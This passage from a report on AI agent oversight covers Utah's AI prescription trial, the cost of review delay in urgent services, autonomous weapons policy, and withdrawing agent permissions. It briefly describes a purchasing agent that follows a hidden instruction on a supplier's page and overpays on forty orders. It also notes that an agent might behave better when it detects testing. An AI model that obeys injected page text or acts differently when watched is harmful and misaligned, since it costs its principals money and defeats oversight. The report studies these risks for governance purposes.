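TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, criticised the agreement in *JAMA Health Forum* for leaving Doctronic's responsibility for injuries unclear. She later said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts had not settled the question, mostly because nobody had yet brought it before them.

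In its terms of service, Doctronic asserted that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited each claim to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its May memorandum, the Office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals in the trial. The Office now requires companies in the programme to insure against harm caused by their AI or cover the cost themselves, and forbids them to disclaim liability broadly.

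In its FAQ, the Office describes the doctor named on every renewal as an "accountable practitioner". After phase one, however, that doctor may not see a case until the pharmacy has received the renewal, and in phase three may never see it. The Division has also agreed not to discipline a doctor who only lends their name. Punishing doctors for decisions they had no part in would be unfair, but without the threat of discipline, the name on the prescription gives patients little protection. They would have to rely mainly on Doctronic and its insurer.

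Mello also warned of "scope creep", in which a company changes its product after approval with much less scrutiny than at first. The agreement allows this because it has no rule that sends a substantially changed version back to phase one, even though Doctronic is expected to keep updating the AI. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, hopes to add some injectable drugs once the system has proved safe. The Office could reduce the risk by requiring major updates and new types of drug to start again under full review.

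### Whether the AI needs the patient's full record

Surescripts shows which medicines a patient has received, but it generally lacks the test results, blood pressure readings and doctors' notes in a full medical record. In its May memorandum, the Office considered three ways to deal with this:

- **Require a full record.** The AI could renew a prescription only if it could retrieve the patient's record, or if the patient agreed to a free video appointment.
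- **Encourage one.** Doctronic would recommend one of these steps and record why any patient declined, but the patient could still get a renewal.
- **Change nothing.**

The Office chose encouragement over a strict requirement. It argued that a requirement would exclude many of the people the trial is meant to help, since about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. It also pointed out that telehealth doctors and pharmacists already renew prescriptions without full records.

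The memorandum acknowledges that the comparison is limited, because a pharmacist can talk to the patient face to face and a full record matters most in long-term treatment. But two of its reasons for choosing encouragement are weak. It claims that the list of eligible drugs already excludes those for which a record would matter most, yet its examples of drugs that call for laboratory results include metformin and statins, which are both on the list. It also counts the doctor's approval of every renewal as a safeguard, although that approval ends with phase one.

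The Office proposed stricter rules for some drugs. Before renewing a blood thinner such as apixaban, the AI would have to ask about signs of bleeding, including bleeding in the brain, newly started medicines that interact with the drug, and recent or planned invasive procedures. If the patient reported any of these, the AI would have to pass the case to a doctor. The patient would have to see a doctor after about 90 days and then twice a year, with current test results on file. Chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would require a blood test within 30 days of the first renewal. These rules seem better than a single policy for every drug because they require test results where missing them is most dangerous.

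### The argument from missed medication

The case for the trial depends largely on the harm from patients not taking their medicine. The Office's memorandum cites estimates that missed medication is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and costs $100–300 billion. A new patient in Utah may wait weeks or months for an appointment, while the AI could renew an eligible prescription in minutes.

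These figures greatly overstate what faster renewals could achieve, because people also stop taking medicine when they forget, dislike the side effects or cannot pay. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting a prescription, and that share includes people who can't afford the medicine. Utah pharmacists can already give patients who run out an emergency refill without a doctor's approval, provided the drug is not a controlled substance and the pharmacy has the prescription on file. The refill can cover 30 days or the amount last dispensed.

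The benefit could still be substantial, but the trial has not yet shown it. After three months, the Office had only anecdotes about benefits such as round-the-clock access and help in several languages, because it had left most measurements of benefit for later phases. Counting renewals in those phases would not be enough, since many users might have obtained their medicine anyway. The Office could offer the service to randomly chosen patients first and use pharmacy records to check whether they went without medicine less often than other patients.

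### Where the trial stands, and the new pilots

Doctronic was still in phase one seven months after the trial began, although its executives expected to move to automatic renewals soon. By then, the Office had commissioned an independent review of the company's figures. The agreement's original term ended in October 2026, and according to the Office's FAQ, the Office decides whether to extend it.

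The programme now also includes renewal pilots from Legion Health and August AI, and a physical therapy pilot from Expect Fitness. In October, Utah approved the first pilot in which an AI can prescribe a medicine the patient has not had before. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported that the company, Nolla Health, would treat acne from $4.99 a month. Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also signed on, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*.

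Stevens (2026) reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the new pilots came with outside evaluators. Evaluators approved by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy will examine new proposals, and auditing firms and academic health organisations will check companies' decision logs and test their safeguards. A separate panel of doctors, researchers and lawyers, including Mello, advises on proposals, but the Office's *Clinical AI Advisory Network* states that the Office makes every decision.

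Nolla's AI may prescribe only certain creams and gels for mild or moderate acne. It must turn away or escalate patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne. The Office's FAQ sets out three stages of review:

1. Two independent doctors approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy.
2. Doctors review prescriptions weekly, after the AI has issued them. To reach this stage, the AI must agree with doctors at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases and never miss a "hard stop", such as a pregnancy.
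3. Doctors audit at least 10% of prescriptions each month, as well as every case with a reported adverse event or clinical disagreement.

A severe adverse event or critical system failure would return the AI to full human review.

This design is better than Doctronic's because it has a second reviewer from the start, a numerical threshold and a separate test for the most dangerous mistakes. The agreement rate has the same weakness, since the 5% of permitted disagreements could be trivial or serious. The test for hard stops may also provide weak evidence if few patients have a condition that should stop the AI. If only 20 of 300 patients did, the AI could handle all 20 correctly and still miss about 14% of such patients in wider use. The Office could get much stronger evidence by testing the AI on several hundred realistic cases that should all trigger a hard stop.

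## Time-critical services: weighing the cost of delay against the cost of error

Prior approval protects people only if the case can wait for it. A hardship notice can usually wait, but a person in cardiac arrest cannot wait ten minutes for a reviewer, and a short circuit on a power line can wreck equipment in under a second. In time-critical services, an organisation has to weigh the harm that review prevents against the harm that the delay causes.

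### Comparing the two costs

Suppose a company runs an alarm service for elderly people who live alone. When someone presses the button on their pendant, an AI agent talks to them and decides whether to send a neighbour, a nurse or an ambulance. A wrong choice does $10,000 of harm on average. The agent's choices are wrong in 2% of calls when it acts alone, and 1% are still wrong after a person has reviewed them. Each review takes up $20 of the reviewer's time and holds up help by ten minutes. If each minute of delay does *d* dollars of harm, the average costs per call are:

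- Acting alone: 0.02 × $10,000 = $200
- Review first: 0.01 × $10,000 + $20 + 10*d* = $120 + 10*d*

The two costs are equal when *d*, the cost of a minute's delay, is $8. Below that, review is worth the wait. At $20 a minute, review costs $320, so the agent should act alone.

A small risk of a fatal mistake can reverse this result. Suppose the agent, acting alone, makes a fatal mistake in 1 call in 10,000, and the company values a death at $10 million. That adds $1,000 to the average cost of a call. If review would prevent half of these deaths, it adds only $500 to a reviewed call. Even at $20 a minute, review now costs $820 and acting alone costs $1,200. Review would cost less at any fatal risk above about 1 in 42,000. By the rule of three, the company would need about 125,000 calls without a fatal mistake to rule out a risk that high.

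If the ten-minute delay also caused one extra death in every 10,000 calls, review would cost $1,820 and the agent should act alone. The company therefore has to include the rare outcomes of both review and acting alone. It also has to check whether the answer changes within the range of plausible figures, because if it does, the calculation doesn't settle whether the agent should act alone.

Assuming that each minute of delay does the same harm is also a simplification. For many of the Australian lender's borrowers, a day's delay does little harm until the 21-day limit passes and the lender has broken the law. In a cardiac arrest, delay does severe harm from the first minute. Where the harm stays low until a known deadline, a review that finishes in time adds very little.

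### A formula for how much to review

The choice doesn't have to be all or nothing. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose a formula for the share of its actions that an agent should take without review. They call this share *a*. In the version below, *c* is the cost of one review, *h* is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β measures how much errors spread as more actions go unreviewed. The average cost per action is then:

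T(*a*) = *c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + β*a*)

In one example of how errors spread, a purchasing agent reads a supplier's web page that contains a hidden instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent then overpays by 20% on forty orders before the monthly review. A clerk who misread the page would probably have placed one bad order.

To find the cheapest share, set the derivative of T to zero, which gives −*c* + *h* + 2β*ha* = 0. The solution is:

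*a* = (*c* − *h*) / (2β*h*)

This applies only when *h* is less than *c* and the result is no more than 1. If the expected harm exceeds the cost of review, the cheapest share is zero and a person should review everything. For the alarm service, the expected harm is $200 and review costs $20, so by this rule a person should review every call, however urgent.

That is clearly wrong for the most urgent calls, because the formula has no term for delay. It also assumes that reviewers catch every error. Both problems are easy to fix by setting *c* to the full cost of a reviewed call, $120 + 10*d*, where *d* is the cost of a minute's delay. If β is 1.5, as in Darapaneni and colleagues' illustration, and a minute of delay costs $20, the total cost is lowest when the agent acts alone on one call in five. It should act alone on every call only if a minute of delay costs at least $68. The threshold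 was $8 in the simple comparison, which ignored the way errors spread.

The accuracy of these numbers depends on the estimate of β, and Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has estimated the formula's parameters. In one example, they give an optimum of 0.78 for an agent whose expected harm is a third of the review cost, but the formula gives 0.67 for that ratio and 0.78 for a ratio of 0.3. The formula also treats all calls alike, but the company would choose which fifth to leave unreviewed, presumably urgent calls of a kind the agent handles well. Darapaneni and colleagues make much the same point when they recommend a separate level of autonomy for each class of action.

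The law may require review of some decisions regardless of cost, and the organisation can't review more cases than its staff can handle.

### How a queue lengthens the delay

The ten-minute delay in the example is an average, and it depends on how busy the reviewer is. Suppose one reviewer can clear 12 calls an hour. In the standard model of a queue, the average time from a call's arrival to the end of its review is 1/(12 − arrivals per hour), in hours:

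| Calls per hour | Average time to a decision | Delay cost per minute at which review stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 minutes | $8.00 |
| 9 | 20 minutes | $4.00 |
| 11 | 60 minutes | $1.33 |

The model assumes that calls arrive independently at a steady average rate, that review times vary randomly around five minutes, and that the reviewer takes calls in order without a break. It gives the long-run average, and individual calls can take much longer. Even at 6 calls an hour, about one call in twenty takes more than half an hour.

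Neither the agent's nor the reviewer's performance changes from row to row. But review that is well worth the wait on a quiet day may do more harm than good on a busy one.

Emergencies raise the number of calls when delay does the most harm. If a heatwave brought 24 calls an hour for two hours, the reviewer would end with a backlog of about 24, and the next caller would wait about two hours. Once calls fell back to 6 an hour, clearing the backlog would take another four hours. The reviewer might spend only 30 seconds on each call to shorten the queue, but would then miss more errors. The agent may also make more mistakes than usual, since a heatwave brings unusual cases. The agent's error rate and the reviewer's miss rate from an ordinary week may not hold in an emergency, so the company should test both in a simulated surge.

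### Machines that already act without waiting

The automated external defibrillators in places such as railway stations and gyms read a person's heart rhythm through pads on the chest and determine whether a shock could help. Each minute without resuscitation or a shock reduces the chance of survival by roughly 7 to 10%, so there is no time to consult a cardiologist. The rescuer makes only the checks that a layperson can make in seconds. Before attaching the pads, they check that the person has collapsed and is not breathing normally. On most public models, they also make sure that nobody is touching the patient before pressing the shock button. They aren't expected to check the device's analysis of the heart rhythm, which a layperson couldn't do.

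The acceptable error rates depend on how much harm each error does. In 1997 the American Heart Association recommended that automated external defibrillators withhold a shock from more than 99% of normal rhythms, but set a lower minimum of 90% for detecting the main rhythm that needs a shock. If the device misses that rhythm, it can still detect it later, because it checks again about every two minutes.

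Defibrillators implanted in the chest act with no rescuer present, and for years doctors set them to respond within seconds. In MADIT-RIT, a trial of 1,500 patients published in 2012, one group's devices waited a minute before treating moderately fast rhythms. These devices gave far fewer inappropriate treatments than those with the usual settings, and the patients were no more likely to die. Some of those rhythms stop by themselves, so waiting was better than responding as fast as possible, even in this time-critical use.

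A protective relay measures the current and voltage on a power line and opens a circuit breaker when it detects a fault, typically within about a tenth of a second. Engineers calculate its settings in advance. Many faults on overhead lines, such as those caused by lightning, are brief, so the equipment often reconnects the line automatically a moment later.

Relays can also spread a failure. On 14 August 2003, a relay in Ohio disconnected a heavily loaded line because the high current and low voltage resembled a distant short circuit. The load shifted to other lines, whose relays disconnected them in turn, and within about seven minutes some 50 million people in the United States and Canada were losing power. Each relay measured only its own line, and only the operators in the local control room could have judged the state of the whole network. They had time to reduce the load, but their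 alarm software had failed almost two hours before the Ohio relay disconnected its line, so they did not realise that they needed to.

Defenders usually have minutes to respond to a cyberattack. When the security company Splunk tested ransomware in 2022, a typical program took 43 minutes to encrypt almost 100,000 files, and the fastest took under six. Many companies therefore let software disconnect an infected computer from the network immediately, and have an analyst decide what to do next. If the software disconnects a laptop by mistake, reconnecting it is easy. But disconnecting a hospital's records server could harm patients within minutes, and an attacker might fake an infection to cause this, so a sensible rule would require human approval before software disconnects such machines.

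Defenders in a hurry can also skip safeguards that take little time. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update, meant to help detect new kinds of attack, to its customers' computers all at once. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million computers had crashed, and many needed repair by hand. Sending the update to a small group first would probably have exposed the fault, and would have delayed protection for everyone else by perhaps an hour or two.

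### The US directive on autonomous weapons

Weapons pose the same problem with higher stakes, since a missile may reach a ship before anyone could approve a response. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it puts most of the scrutiny before the weapon enters service. It doesn't require a person to approve each shot, though an article in War on the Rocks, a defence magazine, points out that officials and commentators often cite such a requirement.

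Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces field it. They check that the weapon can complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, and that it will stop or wait for its operator if it can't. They also check whether it is legal and how it performs in realistic tests, including against an enemy trying to defeat it. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings requires a new review.

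Certain defensive weapons are exempt from this senior review. The main exemption covers weapons that protect staffed bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks that leave very little time or arrive in overwhelming numbers. It has three limits:

- The weapon may select only materiel, such as missiles or drones, and not people.
- The armed forces may use it only for local defence.
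- An operator must be able to intervene and stop it before it does unacceptable damage.

Exempt weapons still need ordinary testing and legal review. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the directive also requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, and training in what the system can and cannot do.

This exemption is well designed because it applies only where waiting is plainly dangerous and narrows the permission in return. But its limits work only if the weapon identifies its target correctly. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery mistook a returning British jet for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. The battery's human operators had about a minute to decide. A rule that allows a system to fire only at missiles does not protect an aircraft that the system has mislabelled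 as a missile, and a supervisor who sees only that label can do little to correct the error.

It is hard to judge how well the senior review works. The department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or which weapons have gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The directive excludes cyber weapons, although they may leave the least time for human approval.

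Some of its details may have changed since 2023. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected that hurriedly rewriting it and weakening the safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident so that allies would stop hosting US forces. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate panel has approved its own rules.

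### Ways to keep both speed and oversight

The alarm company has several options between reviewing every call first and reviewing none, and it can combine them.

| Arrangement | How it works for an alarm call | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Authority agreed in advance | The agent sends an ambulance at once for a fixed list of symptoms | Judgment about the individual case |
| Reversible holding action | The agent asks a neighbour to sit with the caller while a reviewer decides | The cost of the holding action, which may become the final answer by neglect |
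| Act first, review at once | The agent sends an ambulance, which a reviewer can recall on the way | Protection from harm that happens before the recall |
| Time limit with a safe default | If no reviewer decides within ten minutes, the agent sends an ambulance | Human decisions in busy periods |
| More reviewers | A second reviewer shares the queue | Money, with no benefit if the deadline is a few seconds |

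Defibrillators, relays and the trading controls described earlier all rely on authority agreed in advance. This arrangement is the only one in the table that works in a fraction of a second without risking harm that someone must later undo. It suits cases that people can describe beforehand, and someone has to keep the description up to date. The Ohio relay followed its settings, but they did not suit the load on the line that day.

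A holding action reduces the cost of waiting. If a neighbour's presence cut that cost from $20 a minute to $2, reviewing first would cost $140 instead of $320. That is cheaper than letting the agent act alone if the neighbour's visit costs less than $60. Similarly, if a borrower says that tomorrow's repayment will leave no money for food, the Australian lender's agent could postpone the payment at once and leave the decision on relief to an officer.

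Letting the agent act first and reviewing the action immediately afterwards removes the delay, but the value of this approach depends on how much harm a recall can undo. If the reviewer still catches half of the errors, and a prompt recall undoes 80% of the harm from each error caught, the average cost is $140. If recalls undo none of the harm, the average cost is $220, which is worse than having no reviewer. The $20 review is worthwhile only if recalls undo more than 20% of the harm from the errors it catches.

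When review has a time limit, the most important choice is what happens by default if the limit expires. Doing nothing is the safer default for a refusal letter, but sending help is usually safer for an alarm call. The company would also have to track how often the limit expires. In the queue model, if the reviewer still checks late calls afterwards, a ten-minute limit would expire on about 37% of calls at 6 calls an hour and about 85% at 11 an hour. At the busiest times, a person would decide only a small minority of calls, even if the service claimed to have a human decision-maker.

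A second reviewer is often cheaper than it looks. At 11 calls an hour, two reviewers sharing one queue would cut the average time to a decision from 60 minutes to just over six. They would be idle more than half the time, which a manager may see as waste, but that spare time keeps the queue short. If a reviewer costs $240 an hour, the second one pays for itself once each minute of delay to a call costs more than about 41 cents.

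### Testing a claim of urgency

An organisation that wants less review has a reason to call its service urgent. A reviewer can test this claim by asking what happens to whom, and when, if nobody acts. A cardiologist can cite survival rates for each minute of delay, and the alarm company could compare its callers' outcomes with how long they waited. If the answer is a missed launch date, business lost to a competitor or higher staff costs, the pressure is commercial. Those losses may still deserve weight, but the organisation should not count them as harm to the people it serves.

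It also helps to know which step causes the delay. Supporters of Utah's prescription trial stressed that new patients may wait weeks for an appointment. The AI can spare patients that wait even if a doctor approves every renewal, so the wait is a much better argument for using the AI than for removing the doctor. The argument for removing the doctor depends on how long renewals wait for approval and how many patients run out of medicine in that time.

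A service can need fast actions without needing fast approval of the system that takes them. A drone attack may last minutes, but the armed forces can review an anti-drone weapon months earlier. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told reviewers to treat delay in handling counter-drone requests as an operational risk. Hegseth also wanted a single process that would cut one kind of approval, for tested systems, from months to days or weeks. Faster approval may be justified if bases lack protection now and the drones keep changing, but the speed of an attack doesn't justify it by itself.

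*Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 5 November memo in which Hegseth told officials to record every delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". Recording the harm from delay is a good idea, since it usually goes unnoticed. But this rule also records a risk when a reviewer correctly rejects a dangerous weapon, and the article mentions no matching record for approving one. A fairer log would include the expected harm of both choices and what happened afterwards.

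A final test is whether the organisation will pay for speed in other ways. If the alarm company says that every minute matters but refuses to hire a second reviewer, it probably cares more about saving money than about its callers.

### Why emergency authority needs an end date

Even a real emergency justifies extra autonomy only while it lasts. The alarm company might let its agent act alone during a heatwave because reviewers cannot keep up. When calls return to normal, that reason no longer applies, but the company will be used to the savings and may cite the agent's heatwave record to justify continuing. If the agent handled 200 calls without a serious error, its serious error rate could still be as high as 1.5%, and the record would be weak evidence of how it handles ordinary calls.

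A weakness of Directive 3000.09 is that it lets the deputy secretary of defense waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need" without limiting how long a waiver lasts. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping such waivers when it revised the policy. It also notes that the directive itself, unlike the waivers, is valid for at most ten years. The White House memorandum sets better limits on a different kind of exception. It tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate its AI policy, but allows waivers of up to one year, which the head of the agency must report within 30 days.

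Darapaneni and colleagues recommend end dates for emergency data collection by governments, so that someone has to review powers taken during a pandemic before they become normal. But an end date alone may not achieve much. Sixteen surveillance provisions of the US Patriot Act of 2001 were due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress made fourteen permanent in 2006 and repeatedly extended the other two until they lapsed in 2020.

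The rule should therefore make it harder to renew the agent's emergency authority than to let it expire. The alarm company could define an emergency as more than 15 calls in an hour and let the agent act alone for up to 12 hours at a time. A manager who is not responsible for the service's costs would have to confirm, before each renewal, that calls were still above the limit and that no extra reviewers were available. If nobody did so, the agent would go back to waiting for approval.

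## How to monitor, narrow and withdraw permission

An organisation gives an agent permission based on the evidence available at the time, and that evidence can go out of date. The supplier may replace the agent's model, or the officers who used to catch its errors may leave. If the organisation could only widen permission, the agent would keep acting alone after the reasons for trusting it had gone.

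At least five kinds of change should reopen the decision. For the Australian lender, they might work as follows:

| Trigger | How the lender would notice | First response |
|---|---|---|
| An incident | A complaint, an overturned refusal or an officer's report | Stop that type of action and recheck similar past cases |
| A worsening error rate | Officers check a random sample every week | Return the affected cases to prior approval |
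| A changed model or tool | The supplier's notice, and a fixed set of test cases that the lender runs daily | Keep the old version in service, or run the new one in shadow |
| Conditions outside those tested | A rising share of unfamiliar employers, documents or reasons for hardship | Send the unfamiliar cases to an officer |
| Loss of reviewers or of the fallback | Staff rotas, queue lengths and failed drills | Narrow what the agent may do |

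A shortage of reviewers needs a different response from the others, because moving the agent from L5 down to L4 requires more approvals and makes the shortage worse. The lender would do better to limit the agent to actions that are easy to undo, such as postponing one repayment, and keep its remaining officers for refusals.

The lender also has to choose how many errors trigger a response. A lower threshold detects problems sooner but causes more false alarms. Suppose officers check 100 decisions a week and normally find errors in 2% of them. If six errors in a week trigger a response, chance alone will cause a false alarm about once in 65 weeks, but a doubling of the true error rate would take almost five weeks on average to detect. A threshold of four errors would detect the doubling in under two weeks on average, but would cause a false alarm about one week in seven. The lender could use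 both, with four errors prompting officers to check more cases and six returning the work to prior approval.

### Tying permission to current evidence

Mehdi Shajari has designed a scheme that adjusts permission automatically as the evidence for it changes, in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*. The example is an agent that trades shares, and the scheme works in six steps:

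1. The person or organisation that the agent acts for sets a fixed ceiling, such as $30,000 per order. Neither the agent nor the scheme can raise it.
2. The system collects evidence about the agent, such as test results and monitoring reports.
3. It checks whether each piece of evidence is valid, meaning authentic and in date, and whether it is applicable, meaning that present conditions match the ones it covers.
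4. Evidence that passes both checks can support claims, such as "this agent can trade safely on its own".
5. A policy converts the supported claims into the agent's current permission. With full support, the agent might place live orders of up to $10,000 alone.
6. Whenever the current permission changes, its version number goes up. Every approved order carries the version number under which it was approved.

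The third step is the most useful part of the scheme. If an agent was tested in a calm market and the market then crashes, the test result is still accurate for the calm market but doesn't cover the new conditions. The agent may therefore lose permission even though it hasn't changed and nobody has shown that it is unsafe. The same reasoning covers an agent that rewrites its own memory or learns new skills, because earlier tests may not apply to the changed version.

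The version number applies to actions that have been approved but not yet carried out. Suppose the system approves an order under version 41 and puts it in a queue. Before the order leaves the queue, new evidence leads to a lower trading limit for the agent, and the permission moves to version 42. A program that only worked through the queue would still send the order. In Shajari's scheme, a checkpoint compares the two version numbers just before the order reaches the broker and rejects the order because they differ. The agent can request approval again, but the order must then qualify under version 42.

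Shajari tested a prototype with a simulated broker. When the tester switched the market from normal to unfamiliar, the agent's order limit fell from $10,000 to $1,000. It also lost permission to trade live and could only propose practice orders for a person to approve. When the market returned to normal, the agent got its permission back. The checkpoint rejected an order approved under version 1 once version 2 was in force, and nothing reached the broker. An irrelevant change to a dashboard's colour theme had no effect. Given the same evidence, a second, more tolerant policy still allowed live orders of up to $5,000, so the result depends heavily on who writes the policy.

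These tests show that the mechanism follows its rules, but not that it would detect a real problem, because the tester told it that the market had changed. Shajari acknowledges that the old permission stays in force if nobody observes a change, and that the scheme cannot recall an order once an outside broker has accepted it. An agent that can tell a test from real work might also behave better in the test, and the scheme has no check for this.

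The prototype keeps one version number for everything the agent may do. If the lender used the prototype and lowered the limit on deferrals, every refusal that an officer had approved but not yet sent would need approval again. This is safe but creates unnecessary work, and in a busy week it could delay some replies beyond the 21-day limit. Separate version numbers for each type of action would avoid this, and Shajari mentions them as a possible extension.

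### How permission drifts upward

Even under a fixed ceiling, people can expand an agent's permissions little by little. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a dominant failure in financial services. A firm introduces an agent to support human decisions, then drops one confirmation step and later raises a threshold. Eventually the agent has the powers of a high-risk system, although no one decided to grant them, and the firm still governs it as a cautious pilot.

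Small changes to an agent's permission can add up to a large increase in risk because their effects multiply. Suppose the lender makes four changes in a year: it allows longer deferrals, accepts larger loans, lowers the confidence threshold below which the agent must escalate, and halves the sample that officers check. If each change raises the expected harm from unreviewed work by half, the four together raise it about fivefold. A manager might reasonably approve any one of these changes and would probably refuse a fivefold increase, but the combined increase is never submitted for approval.

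Divided responsibility makes this harder to notice. Joshi and colleagues describe a firm where the product team owns the model, engineers own the infrastructure and the compliance team owns the policy, so nobody can later work out who authorised an action. Their system logs which version of the rules applied to each decision, which would help an investigator. Outside supervision may not solve the problem either. Joshi and colleagues note that model risk guidance from US banking regulators in April 2026 excludes agentic AI, while leaving each bank responsible for governing it.

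### A register with owners and expiry dates

A simple remedy is to write every permission down in one place. Zeltser (2026), in *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, proposes a table for security teams with one row for each workflow in which an agent's mistakes would be costly or hard to reverse. Each row records five decisions, and every grant has an owner and an expiry date. The lender's row for short deferrals might read:

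| Column | Entry for one-month deferrals |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | The agent reads files and changes repayment dates alone, but needs approval to send a refusal |
| Accountable person | The head of the hardship team |
| Gate | An officer can reverse a deferral before the next repayment is due |
| Residual risk | A deferral that leaves the borrower worse off; the agent may grant only one per borrower |
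| Reevaluation trigger | Six errors in a weekly sample, or any new model version; the row expires on 30 June |

As with emergency authority, the agent loses its autonomy unless somebody signs a renewal. This works only if the autonomy actually ends on the expiry date. Zeltser says that each row needs enforcement, through software settings or manual checks. The lender could issue the agent access credentials that stop working on 30 June, so the agent would stop if nobody renewed the row.

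Triggers for withdrawing autonomy need as much thought as dates. In a summary for the training organisation SANS, Zeltser gives the example of an agent that removes phishing emails and loses autonomy if it removes two legitimate messages in a quarter. Whether two is a sensible limit depends on how many emails the agent removes. If 1 removal in 1,000 is a mistake and the agent makes 1,000 removals a quarter, it would reach the limit in about 25% of quarters. At 10,000 removals a quarter, it would almost always reach the limit, even with the same error rate. The count also includes only the mistakes that someone notices.

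If the register's owners renew it one row at a time, they could still miss drift. Once or twice a year, someone should compare the whole register with the first version senior managers approved, and ask whether they would grant all the current permissions today.

### Waymo's return to the freeway, and its removal

Waymo's driverless cars lost part of their permission twice in 2026. In May, several drove into freeway sections closed for construction, and the company paused its freeway rides. In June, it filed a recall describing more than a dozen such incidents and updated the software to handle closures better. By the end of July, its cars were about to return to freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*).

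The update did not solve the problem. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. On 11 November, California's DMV barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The DMV's statement called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the incidents had continued despite earlier restrictions and corrections, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*. The ban applies to Waymo's driverless deployment and testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

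Waymo then went further than California required by pausing driverless freeway rides everywhere it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the state's DMV has no authority. This made sense if cars in other states had the same weakness. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that rides on city streets continued, as did freeway tests with trained specialists at the wheel.

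Waymo says that the Route 101 incident caused no collisions or injuries. The company's strong overall safety record, described earlier, is weak evidence about freeway closures, because closures make up a tiny part of all driving. In Shajari's terms, the record is valid but mostly not applicable. The record also varies by city. In the insurance institute's study, Waymo's crash rate was 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% below in Los Angeles, but only 35% below in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

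If Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on open freeways, the DMV's ban puts some passengers at higher risk, because they now travel with a human driver instead. Judging this would require a crash rate for freeways alone. The DMV still seems right to have acted, because the same failure had returned after a fix and the people most at risk were road workers, who had no choice in the matter. It also withdrew only the part of the permission that the incidents had called into question.

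To regain permission to drive on freeways, Waymo must prove that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. As of mid-November, the DMV had given no timetable. July's experience suggests that a software update and a few weeks without incidents would not be enough. Tests on staged closures would be better evidence, though a car that handled 300 of them perfectly could still have a 1% failure rate.

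California has also withdrawn permission completely. Cruise, a rival company, lost its permits for deployment and driverless testing, according to a California State Assembly document. The DMV suspended them in October 2023, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. The DMV also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. This helps to explain the harsher response, because a regulator that narrows a permit relies on the company's reports to know whether the narrower permit is safe.

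### Re-approval after an update

Fixing a fault means changing the system, which may then need new approval. California's requirement for an amended permit is a safe rule for a car company that expands a few times a year. Under a similar rule, a lender that adjusts its agent every week would stop either improving it or reporting the changes.

The FDA can avoid some of this delay by approving software changes in advance, a power Congress confirmed in 2022. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" that describes each planned change, explains how it will be made and tested, and assesses its benefits and risks. For example, the maker of an eye-screening device might want to support a second camera. Its plan would specify how many new images to collect, who would grade them and what share of disease cases the device must detect. The maker could release the new version without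 another application if it passed. The plan would not cover a version that failed or one that screened for a different disease.

The lender cannot describe the next version of a model that another company controls, but it can decide in advance how it will respond to one:

| Change | Response agreed in advance |
|---|---|
| New wording in the agent's instructions | Run the test cases, and keep the current level if the agent passes |
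| A new tool that only reads data | Run the test cases and check where the agent could send the data |
| A new tool that can change records | Assess the permitted level again |
| A new model version | Shadow running, then L4, before any return to L5 |
| A new type of case | Treat it as a new task with no track record |

Comparing the old and new versions on the same cases saves a lot of checking. If they agree on 485 of 500 cases, officers need to read only the other 15 to see whether the update made the results better or worse. The comparison cannot reveal mistakes that both versions make, but those predate the update. The lender should replace some of the test cases regularly, or its developers will end up tuning the agent to pass them.

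Suppliers sometimes change a model without announcing it. Running the test cases every day gives the lender a chance of noticing.

### Who can withdraw permission

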